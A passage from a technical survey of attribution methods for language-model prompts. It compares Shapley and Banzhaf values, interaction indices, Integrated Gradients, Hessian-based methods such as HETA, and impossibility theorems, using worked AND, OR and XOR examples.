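The total error grows as inputs are added, but the number of sets doubles with each added input, so the average error per set falls whenever the total less than doubles. With 18 inputs in two overlapping products, an explanation that gives every input a score of zero has a total insertion error of 128. Its average error over the 262,144 sets is 0.0005, which is almost perfect, because hardly any set completes either product.

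For deletion from a single product, we can calculate the minimum total error directly. The inputs are interchangeable and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so equal scores do at least as well as any others. When d is even, the best score for each input is 2/d, and the total error is the number of ways to choose d/2 inputs from d, minus 1. This total grows exponentially, as You and colleagues conjectured, but the average error per set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d. For 20 inputs, the total is 184,755 and the average is about 0.18.

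The average error is small, but the errors are large in the cases that people care about. Most subsets of the 20 inputs have about ten members, and scores of 0.1 each correctly predict that removing ten inputs lowers the output by 1. But removing a single input also lowers the output by 1, and the scores predict a fall of only 0.1. R² shows the failure more clearly than either total because it compares the errors with how much the output varies. For a product of 20 inputs, the best R² that an additive explanation can reach is about 0.00002.

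The paper's remedy is to score groups of inputs instead of single ones. A group's score counts toward an insertion only when the whole group is present, and toward a deletion when any of its members is missing. With one group for each product, the insertion and deletion errors are both zero. You et al. prove that if an output is a sum of products of inputs, and those products use m different sets of inputs, m groups are always enough.

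Groups of this kind are few-interaction explanations built from AND effects, so the explanations are short only when the output contains few products. For example, four copies of a fact need 15 groups. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but not that there are few of them or that anyone can find them.

You et al. also tested models on only one small group of inputs. They used LIME's additive scores to pick the top fifth of the words in a passage, then had a BERT language model judge from those words alone whether an answer to a question was correct. Its error rate rose from 32% to 48%. Keeping only the top fifth of the patches in images raised an image classifier's error rate from 10% to 33%. Some of this increase may come from the unnatural inputs rather than from missing information, but a single group of high-scoring inputs was not enough to match the models' accuracy on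 the full input.

### Conditions that rule out each kind of explanation

The indices can rule out a short explanation without a search. Counting the parts with total indices above 0.1 is a quick test for explanations that use few inputs, but it misses the vote among 1,001 reviews, where every total index is about 0.025. If the largest effect has share s, an explanation in terms of effects needs at least 0.9/s of them. The table gives the exact conditions, with effects in the product form used for parity.

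| | Few-input, with k parts | Additive | Few-interaction, with m effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out if | every set of k parts has a closed index below 0.9 | the first-order indices sum to less than 0.9 | the m largest shares sum to less than 0.9 |
| Equal sum of 1,000 inputs | needs 900 parts | R² = 1 | needs 900 effects |
| Majority of 1,001 inputs | needs about 989 parts | R² = 0.64 | needs over 166 million effects |
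| Parity of 1,000 inputs | needs all 1,000 parts | R² = 0 | needs 1 effect, involving all 1,000 parts |
| Four copies of a fact | needs all 4 parts | R² = 0.27 | needs 14 of the 15 effects |

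## What do Shapley values report when inputs interact?

Shapley values are among the most widely used attribution scores. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the earnings of a group among its members, and the tool SHAP applies them to machine-learning models. For a prompt, the members are the parts of the input and the value function v gives the earnings. Each part gets one score, so the method has to divide the effect of each interaction among the parts involved.

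### Averaging over orderings

Start with every part removed and put the parts back one at a time, in a random order. Each part changes v by some amount when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orderings:

φᵢ = average of [v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i)]

Leave-one-out uses only the orderings in which the part arrives last, when everything else is already present.

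The AND prompt needs both of its sentences, and the OR prompt needs either one. The lamp prompt with only two switch presses is a third case, the exclusive-or function (XOR), because one press leaves the lamp on and two leave it off.

| Prompt | Change in v if the part arrives first | Change in v if it arrives second | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 | ½ |
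| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the XOR prompt, each press always changes the answer, but it turns the lamp on as often as off, so its average effect is zero.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which Owen and Prieur list:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the value of the full prompt minus the value of the empty one. In attribution this is also called completeness.
- Symmetry: two parts that always have the same effect get the same score.
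- Dummy: a part that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each score is the sum of the scores for the two.

The dummy condition gives a score of zero to any part that never affects the output, but a part can also score zero when it affects the output a great deal, as XOR shows.

Efficiency also requires v to have one fixed value for each mask. If the model writes a new response each time a mask is evaluated, the values can differ, and then terms that should cancel don't. Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the response to each mask and reusing it. They also tried a method that takes less computation, which computes Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the prompt, but its scores don't satisfy efficiency. In one of their examples, the scores sum to 5/4 instead of 2.

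### Splitting each interaction equally

Another formula gives the same scores and shows what happens to interactions. Write v as a sum of AND effects, each of which switches on when all its members are present, and let m(S) be the size of the effect for the set S. As Fumagalli and colleagues explain, each effect is then divided equally among its members:

φᵢ = sum of m(S) / (number of parts in S), over all sets S that contain i

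The AND prompt has one effect, of size 1, and each sentence gets half of it. In the OR prompt, each sentence has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1, because the second sentence adds nothing to the first. Each sentence therefore scores 1 − ½ = ½. In the XOR prompt, each press has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −2, so each press scores 1 − 1 = 0.

If two parts of the input are interchangeable and together raise v from 0 to 1, symmetry and efficiency force both Shapley values to be ½. A reader given only these scores can't tell whether deleting one part would lose the answer or change nothing. Any other rule that satisfies both axioms would give the same scores.

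Shapley values also don't show which parts of the input work together. Suppose a prompt asks two questions about four sentences, where one answer needs two of the sentences and the other needs the remaining two. If v is the fraction of questions answered correctly, every sentence scores ¼, regardless of how the sentences are paired.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever". The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" lowered the correct answer's score the most. An analysis of interactions showed that they lowered it jointly with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which the single-word scores did not show.

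### Dividing variance instead of the output

Art Owen applied the same rule to variance. The Shapley effect of an input is its average contribution when the value of a set is its closed index, the fraction of the variance that the set explains. For independent inputs this simplifies to

Shapley effect of i = sum of share(u) / (number of parts in u), over all sets u that contain i

*SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) proves a formula for ordinary Shapley values that matches the one for Shapley effects. It applies when the experimenter averages over the missing inputs and these are independent. An input's score is the sum of f_u / (number of inputs in u) over every set u that contains it, where f_u is the effect of u in the particular case being explained. These effects can be positive or negative, so they can cancel, unlike the variances over all cases that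 Shapley effects divide among the inputs.

| Prompt | Shapley value, starting from the empty prompt | Shapley value, starting from the average masked prompt | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | ⅜ | ½ |
| OR | ½ | ⅛ | ½ |
| XOR | 0 | −¼ | ½ |
| 2 complaints to count | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The middle column differs between AND and OR because the model already answers the OR prompt for three quarters of masks, so only ¼ remains to be divided. The last column is the same for all four prompts, even though counting involves no interaction and XOR consists entirely of it. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, note that a Shapley effect does not distinguish main effects from interactions.

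For independent inputs, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order index and the total index, because it includes the whole main effect but only part of each interaction. In the AND prompt, the first-order index is ⅓, the Shapley effect is ½ and the total index is ⅔. Iooss and Prieur treat a Shapley effect near zero as a sign that an input contributes little, but this is unreliable when interactions are large. In the log of 1,000 switch presses, for example, each press has a Shapley effect of only 0.001 but a total index of 1.

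Shapley effects are most attractive when inputs depend on each other. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, explain why with linear regression. If two predictors are correlated, either one can explain some of the same variance. Scoring each predictor by itself counts that overlap twice, and scoring each by what it adds to the other leaves the overlap out. Shapley effects average over the orders in which the predictors can be added, which gives half the overlap to each. They are never negative, because knowing another input can't reduce the variance explained.

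The method also works when some combinations never occur. Owen and Prieur use the example of a sea turtle's weight, with two inputs: whether the turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs. Suppose half the turtles are male, a quarter are females with eggs and a quarter are females without. Eggs add 10 kilograms, and nothing else affects weight. Knowing about the eggs explains all the variance. Knowing the sex explains a third of it, because males never carry eggs. The Shapley effects are therefore

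eggs: ½ × (1 + ⅔) = ⅚

sex: ½ × (⅓ + 0) = ⅙

Sex gets a sixth of the credit although, once we know about the eggs, it makes no difference to weight.

With dependent inputs, the Shapley effect can also fall outside the range between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur show this for the function x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are correlated. If all three inputs are standard normal and that correlation is 0.7, x₃ has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.29.

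### Why Shapley values can predict masked outputs badly

The prediction of v for a mask from Shapley values is the value of the empty prompt plus the scores of the parts that remain. Efficiency guarantees that this prediction is right for the full prompt and the empty one, but not for any mask in between.

If every mask counts equally, the best additive score for a part is its average effect when a fair coin toss decides whether to keep or mask each other part. Covert and colleagues prove that these scores are the Banzhaf values of game theory. Shapley values average the same effects with different weights. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes this as choosing how many other parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size.

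In a long prompt, choosing sentences by coin toss and computing a Shapley value rely on subsets of mostly different sizes. With 1,000 sentences, coin tosses nearly always keep between 450 and 550, while a Shapley value puts about 90% of its weight on subsets outside that range.

When a prompt contains four copies of a fact and any one is enough for the model to answer, adding a copy changes v only if the other three are absent. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of the other copies, all three are absent one time in eight, so each copy's Banzhaf value is ⅛. If the copies are added in random order, each comes first one time in four, so its Shapley value is ¼.

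| Scores | Constant | Score per copy | Prediction with one copy | Prediction with all four | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 11/16 | ⅛ | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| Shapley | 0 | ¼ | 0.25 | 1 | −3.27 |

The true value is 1 in both prediction columns. A negative R² means the scores predict worse than always predicting the average value of v. Choosing a better constant for the Shapley scores raises their R² only to 0.

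Fourier coefficients show where the two kinds of score differ. Butler and colleagues give conversion formulas which, in the notation used here, are

Banzhaf value of i = 2cᵢ

Shapley value of i = sum of 2c_u / (number of parts in u), over all sets u that contain i and have an odd number of parts

Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for two-sentence prompts, which have no interactions among three or more parts. For a lamp with five switch presses, each press has a Banzhaf value of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/5, and the Shapley predictions have an R² of −0.2. Adding a sixth press makes every Shapley value 0, because the only interaction then has an even number of parts.

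SHAP's R² can also be negative on language models. Butler and colleagues report that it was below 0 in the SPEX comparisons by Kang and colleagues, which tested predictions on 10,000 random masks per example. SHAP did much worse than the lasso, a regression that fits additive scores directly to masked outputs. Some of the gap may be estimation error, since exact Shapley values require every mask and each method had only a limited number. But the examples above show that even exact Shapley values can have a negative R². They are meant to divide the difference in output between the full and the empty prompt, and a fair division can predict the output poorly when half the prompt is missing.

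### Can an irrelevant input get the largest score?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that Shapley values can point to the wrong inputs. They count an input as relevant in a given case if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, meaning a set of inputs that guarantees the output, from which no input can be dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already found functions for which an irrelevant input scores higher than a relevant one. *A Refutation* proves that, for any number of inputs from four upward, an irrelevant input can have the highest score.

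Their four-input example can describe a model that sends a customer a reminder if the customer has agreed to reminders and exactly one of three documents is missing. Suppose a customer has agreed and sent all three documents, so the model sends no reminder. The three document inputs guarantee this output, and no set of inputs that leaves one of them out does, so the agreement is irrelevant.

To compute v for a set of inputs, Huang and Marques-Silva fix those inputs and average the output over coin tosses for the rest. This gives the agreement a score of 0.17 and each document −0.12. The agreement raises the chance of a reminder by 3/16 (from 3/16 to 3/8) if it comes first in the ordering, by ¼ if one or two documents come before it, and by nothing if all three do. The average of 3/16, ¼, ¼ and 0 is about 0.17. The problem remains without averaging over coin tosses. If removed documents count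 as missing and a removed agreement counts as a refusal, the scores are ¼ for the agreement and −1/12 for each document.

One reply is that the signs of the scores matter. The documents have negative scores because they made a reminder less likely, and the agreement has a positive score because it made one more likely. Together the scores explain why this customer's chance of a reminder is 0 when the average is 3/16. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and reject it. In their view, the agreement is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it, so it should not get credit for either.

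The reply is right about the arithmetic. The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero only for inputs that never change v, and the agreement changes v for some sets. But the reply doesn't justify the common practice of ranking inputs by the size of their scores and treating the top one as the reason for the output. Here, someone following that practice would conclude that the customer's agreement was the main reason for not sending a reminder.

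Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for ten inputs, Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one in at least about 2²⁴⁷ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes/no functions. That is a tiny fraction, but they describe the bound as loose, so the true number may be much larger. The result doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

### Giving interactions their own scores

Interaction indices score groups of parts as well as single parts, up to a chosen group size called the order. Order 1 gives ordinary Shapley values. For a two-sentence prompt, order 2 recovers everything that the equal split hides:

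| Prompt | First part | Second part | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 |

If a prompt has interactions larger than the chosen order, the index must assign them to smaller groups. The Shapley–Taylor index divides each of them equally among its subsets of the largest permitted size and leaves the smaller effects unchanged. Faith-Shap instead fits all the scores together to predict v as closely as possible, weighting masks as Shapley values do and matching v exactly on the full and empty prompts.

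Suppose a prompt asks for the total of three invoices and the model needs all three sentences to answer. Faith-Banzhaf, also in the table, is the version that gives every mask equal weight.

| Method | Constant | Each sentence | Each pair | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0 | ⅓ | none | −0.90 |
| Banzhaf | −¼ | ¼ | none | 0.43 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0 | −⅙ | ½ | 0.81 |
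| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | ⅛ | −¼ | ½ | 0.86 |

Scoring pairs improves the predictions considerably but makes the individual scores harder to interpret. Faith-Shap gives each sentence −⅙, although no sentence makes the correct answer less likely. The negative scores offset the pair scores, which are too high when only two sentences are present. The pair scores are easier to interpret. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) restates the known result that a group's coefficient is its Banzhaf interaction index in the best equal-weight fit whose largest groups are that size. For a pair, this index is the average interaction over all combinations of the other parts being present or absent. Here it is ½ because the third sentence is present in half of them.

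The main obstacle is the number of groups. A prompt with n parts has about nᵈ/d! groups of d parts, so doubling its length multiplies the number of triples by about eight. A prompt of 20 sentences has 1,140 triples, while one of 1,000 sentences has about 166 million. Kang and colleagues note that an existing benchmark for interaction indices used at most 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, avoids listing every group by searching for the few largest effects, which works only if a few effects account for most of the output's variation.

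## What do gradient methods report when inputs interact?

Every masked prompt in a removal experiment requires another run of the model, and computing Shapley values takes many such prompts. Gradient methods avoid most of these runs. They measure how fast the output f changes as an input changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network gives this rate for all inputs at once. But the rate describes the output only near one point, so it may not predict the effect of a change as large as removing a sentence.

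A word can't change by a tiny amount, so on text these methods work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. Three scores are common:

- The gradient of an input number xᵢ is ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- Gradient times input is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value.
- Integrated Gradients is (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x.

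For the last two methods, a token's score is usually the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and suggested an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations were enough to approximate the average gradient.

### The AND and OR prompts as smooth functions

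Let x₁ and x₂ scale the embeddings of the two sentences, from 0 (blank) to 1 (the real text). The simplest smooth functions that agree with the four masks are

AND: f = x₁x₂

OR: f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The gradient is (x₂, x₁) for AND and (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁) for OR.

| Score of each sentence | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the blank prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient halfway between | ½ | ½ |
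| Integrated Gradients from the blank prompt | ½ | ½ |

The gradient exactly equals the leave-one-out score at the full prompt and the effect of adding one sentence alone at the blank prompt. This is because both functions are linear in each input, so the slope equals the change in output when that input goes from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients raises both inputs' scales together from 0 to 1 and averages the slope along the way. The slope for AND rises from 0 to 1 and the slope for OR falls from 1 to 0, so both average ½. Whenever f is linear in each input separately, Integrated Gradients from the blank prompt to the full one gives the Shapley values, so it can't distinguish AND from OR either.

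### Saturation

Model outputs often flatten out, and the gradient is then close to zero even for inputs that made a large difference. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of x = 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct total of 1.

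Probabilities flatten out in the same way. In the earlier example, where each of two sentences adds 4 to the log-odds of an answer, each sentence has a gradient of 0.01 at the full prompt, a leave-one-out score of 0.12 and an Integrated Gradients score of 0.44. The gradient is much smaller than the leave-one-out score because removing a whole sentence moves the output off the flat part of the curve.

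Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that Integrated Gradients can miss influence too. In their example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the baseline is (−1, −1) and the input is (0, 0). The gradient is zero along the whole path, so both inputs score zero, yet increasing x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. But the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there was no difference to explain. The example shows that the scores depend on the baseline, a weaker criticism than failing to explain a change that occurred.

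### The path from the baseline to the input

If f has no jumps, Integrated Gradients scores sum to the output minus its baseline value, a property called completeness. Averaging gradients along any other path between the same two points also satisfies completeness, with each input's slope weighted by how fast that input changes. The path determines how the total is divided among the inputs. If the first sentence of the AND prompt fades in completely before the second begins, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. In the OR prompt, the same path gives the first sentence 1 and the second 0. Averaging the scores over all such orders gives Shapley values.

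Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line from the baseline to the input is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Shapley values can still give different scores from the straight line. Suppose f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit, while Shapley values give x₁ and x₂ ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

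It also argues that computing Shapley values requires mixtures of present and absent inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. The straight line has a similar weakness on text because, as Nguyen notes, it passes through embeddings that match no real token.

These in-between embeddings cause a larger problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to only a few of many blocks called experts. As the embeddings move along the path, the router may switch experts, and the output can jump. Gradients don't capture such a jump. If f were 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, the gradient would be zero on both halves, so every score would be zero even though the output had changed by 1.

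Nguyen measured the completeness residual, the part of the output change that the scores don't account for, on 60 questions answered by the open model OLMoE. When the router chose experts afresh at each point along the path, the median residual was 56% of the change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The residual should shrink steadily toward zero as steps are added, but it did not. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The same code left almost no residual on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral and one from the Qwen family, showed the same pattern.

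If the experts are fixed, the scores explain a modified model that can't change its routing. With routing recomputed, the scores can still be useful despite a large residual. Rankings by Integrated Gradients beat random rankings for 91% of output tokens when Nguyen deleted input tokens in order of score, and for 78% when inserting them. Beating random rankings is a weak test, but it shows that scores can be useful without satisfying completeness. Because of the residual, theorems about complete methods need not apply to Integrated Gradients on such a model.

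### How Taylor terms connect gradients to interactions

A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of products of its inputs' distances from a baseline, with coefficients that come from its derivatives there. For example, the term x₁² involves one input and x₁x₂ involves two. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, use these terms to compare attribution methods. They prove that all the terms involving exactly the inputs in a set add up to the AND effect of that set, the quantity that Shapley values divide equally. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that baseline removal gives the same effects.

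In one of the paper's examples, a model scores a picture as a study room with

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

where each input is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the score is 5. Leave-one-out credits every member of the interaction with the whole of it, so the book scores 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide the interaction into thirds, which gives 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔.

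Those two methods agree here because each object appears in the product only once. In general, Integrated Gradients divides a term in proportion to the powers of its inputs. Compare two functions that both describe the AND prompt:

| Scores of the two sentences | f = x₁x₂ | f = x₁²x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ⅔ and ⅓ |
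| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The two functions have the same value for every mask, so no removal experiment could distinguish them. Gradient methods score them differently because the functions differ when a sentence is partly faded. Whether that difference matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. The model never receives partly faded sentences in use, and someone who wants to know what would happen if a sentence were missing has no reason to give the first sentence twice as much credit as the second.

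Deng and colleagues propose that a fair attribution method should credit each input with all of its own effect, divide the effect of each interaction only among the inputs involved, and leave none of that effect unassigned. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet all three conditions, but each gives the same scores for the AND prompt as for the OR prompt.

### Second derivatives

The second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how the slope for one input changes as the other input changes. It is 1 for the AND prompt and −1 for the OR prompt, so its sign shows whether the sentences reinforce or substitute for each other. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives.

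The Hessian at a single point can't distinguish between interactions that involve different numbers of sentences. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is one interaction among three sentences and x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is three interactions between two, but at the full prompt both have a second derivative of 1 for every pair.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduces Integrated Hessians, which averages second derivatives between the baseline and the input by applying Integrated Gradients twice. For the AND prompt, the method assigns ¼ to each sentence and ½ to the pair. For the OR prompt, it assigns ¾ to each sentence and −½ to the pair. The pair scores have the right signs, but each AND sentence gets individual credit despite having no effect alone, because the second application of Integrated Gradients divides the interaction again.

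ReLU networks need another approach because their outputs consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. *SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the creases by averaging over random noise added to the input, and it can estimate the second derivatives of the smoothed output from ordinary gradients. The main limit is the number of pairs of input values, which is about 17 trillion for a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers in each embedding.

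### HETA

Pramanik and colleagues designed HETA for language models that generate one token at a time. It gives each earlier token a score for its influence on the next one:

score = gate × (½ × curvature + ½ × masking effect)

The gate follows attention, the mechanism by which each position in the model draws on earlier ones. It is large for tokens with strong routes to the position being predicted. The curvature comes from the Hessian of the next token's log-probability. The masking effect measures how much masking that token alone changes the model's predicted distribution.

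HETA measures little interaction between tokens. The paper's theory adds up all second derivatives involving a token, including those shared with other tokens, but its estimator perturbs one token's embedding and records the effect only on that token's gradient, which leaves out the shared derivatives. The remaining second derivatives are zero for the smooth AND and OR functions above, so only the masking effect contributes to the score. Because HETA masks one token at a time, two copies of a fact can both score zero, as in leave-one-out.

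The evidence for HETA is mixed. One test, Soft-NC, perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how much the model's predictions shift. On the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using prompts with distracting sentences between related words, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method scored 2.05. A more familiar test, run on the same model and prompts, deletes the highest-scoring tokens first. On that test, HETA scored 0.60, Integrated Gradients scored 0.52, and GiLOT, which was not in the first comparison, scored 0.59.

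Another test used 2,000 prompts that joined part of a story to a passage answering a science question. It measured the share of the scores on the science passage minus the share on the story. This difference can't exceed 1 under the paper's definition, but the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J and 5.10 for Llama-3.1, so these numbers must be on another scale.

Curvature alone did poorly. Its Soft-NC, averaged over several datasets, was 2.89, compared with 9.78 for the full method, HETA. When the researchers rewrote active sentences as passive ones, token rankings from curvature alone had a correlation of 0.54 with the original rankings, compared with 0.91 for HETA. Curvature does seem to add something to the other parts of HETA, since leaving it out lowered the score on another deletion test from 0.63 to 0.53.

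In the paper's timing tests, 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens took 455 seconds, and 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens took 1,230 seconds. Approximating the Hessian and splitting the longer prompts into overlapping windows reduced their time to 580 seconds, but splitting can miss connections between distant passages.

### When a small gradient justifies ignoring an input

Gradients at a single point can't show that an input is unimportant. Averaged over the whole range of inputs, they can. If the inputs are independent and vary continuously,

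total index of input i ≤ C × mean of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / Var(f)

where C depends only on the distribution of xᵢ. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved this in 2009 for uniform and normal inputs. For an input spread uniformly between 0 and 1, C is 1/π², or about 0.10. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the result to a large class of other distributions.

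The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, which implies that a function with an average of zero and a small slope must be small. Subtracting f's average over xᵢ from f, with the other inputs fixed, leaves the sum of all effects that involve xᵢ. This sum averages to zero over xᵢ and has the same slope as f in that direction, so the inequality limits its variance. Averaging over the other inputs gives the bound.

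Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the smooth OR function are uniform between 0 and 1. The mean squared gradient is ⅓ for each sentence and the variance of f is 7/144, so the upper bound on each sentence's total index is 0.69. The actual index is 4/7, or 0.57. At the full prompt both gradients are zero, so an analyst who looked only there would discard two inputs that are each involved in more than half the variance.

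The bound is useful for discarding inputs. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, suggest ignoring an input if its bound is below, say, 5%. But a high bound does not show that an input has a high total index. In a test function with 20 inputs, Lamboni and colleagues found one input with a total index of 0.173 and a bound of 0.209, and another with an index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1. Computing the derivatives took 210,000 runs of the function, compared with 4.4 million for the indices.

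Weighting the average can tighten the bound. Lamboni and colleagues cite a weight that makes the bound exact for uniform inputs when f is linear in each input, as in the smooth OR function. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a weighted bound for more general distributions.

Second derivatives bound the size of interactions in the same way, though often more loosely, as *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) explains. In the OR example, the bound on the interaction's share is 0.21, and the true share is 1/7, or about 0.14.

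None of these bounds applies to masks that keep or remove each sentence. Roustant and colleagues show that the Poincaré inequality fails when an input's range has a gap. A function can be flat on both sides of the gap and change inside it, where there are no samples. A mask entry can only be 0 or 1, so its range has such a gap. For example, the function 3x² − 2x³ rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but its slope is zero at both points. A sentence could therefore decide the answer even if the gradient with respect to its mask entry is zero at every possible masked prompt.

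If a sentence's gradient stays small at every point between 0 and 1, whatever the other inputs are, the sentence can't have a large effect on the output. If the gradient never exceeds 0.01 in size, removing the sentence can't change the output by more than 0.01 under any mask. Checking this would mean testing the model on endless blends of real and blank text. Estimating the total index directly is simpler. This means removing the sentence from a random sample of masked prompts, which takes two runs of the model per mask.

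## Can attribution scores predict what happens when an input changes?

People often treat attribution scores as predictions. A loan applicant whose salary has a large positive score may conclude that earning more would help, and a developer may decide that an input with a score near zero is safe to ignore. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses for a large class of methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

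### The user's question as a test

The applicant wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls when salary goes up a little. The developer wants to know whether the output changes at all when an input varies over a small range. Both have to decide which of two possible behaviours the model has near a particular input.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this choice as a statistical test. A decision rule takes the attribution scores and picks one of the two behaviours, possibly at random. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and its specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the second. A perfect rule has sensitivity and specificity of 1. A rule that ignores the scores and picks the first behaviour with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which sum to 1.

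The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. For completeness, the baseline value here is the average output over a baseline distribution. Linear, as the proof uses it, means that if a model adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input's score comes from its own function.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a different behaviour further away, where the baseline distribution also has some weight. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

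Under these assumptions, every rule based only on the scores satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so no rule beats random guessing in the worst case.

### Why the scores can't settle the question

A single input is enough to show how the proof works. As in an example from the paper, suppose the input is 0.1, the baseline distribution is uniform between −1 and 1, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.2. Because there is only one input, completeness allows only one score, the output at 0.1 minus the average output between −1 and 1.

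Now take three models that all output 0 at 0.1. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the first rises with a slope of 1, the second falls with a slope of 1, and the third stays at 0. Over the next 0.1 on either side, each model moves in a straight line to some outer level, where it stays. If the outer level is −0.4, the average output is −0.3 for all three models, so each has a score of 0.3. Other outer levels give other scores:

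| Behaviour near 0.1 | Score, outer level −0.4 | Score, outer level 0 | Score, outer level 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| falling | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| flat | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The region that the user cares about makes up only a fifth of the baseline's range, and the model's behaviour in the rest of the range can move the score to any value. A rising model and a falling model can therefore both score 0.3. If a rule answers "rising" with probability p at that score, it is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. These add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right for rising and falling models can't add up to more than 1.

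We can build a model with many inputs by adding up one such curve per input and choosing each curve's outer level separately. Any list of scores can then occur with any list of local behaviours. The inputs in these models don't interact, so the scores fail to predict local behaviour even without the interactions that made them ambiguous for the AND and OR prompts.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem differently, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove a conflict between requirements, but it concerns rankings of correlated inputs when several different models fit the data about equally well.

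### What gradients can tell

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because it is not complete. In the example, the gradient at 0.1 is 1, −1 or 0 depending on the model, so it correctly identifies each model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the change is small enough.

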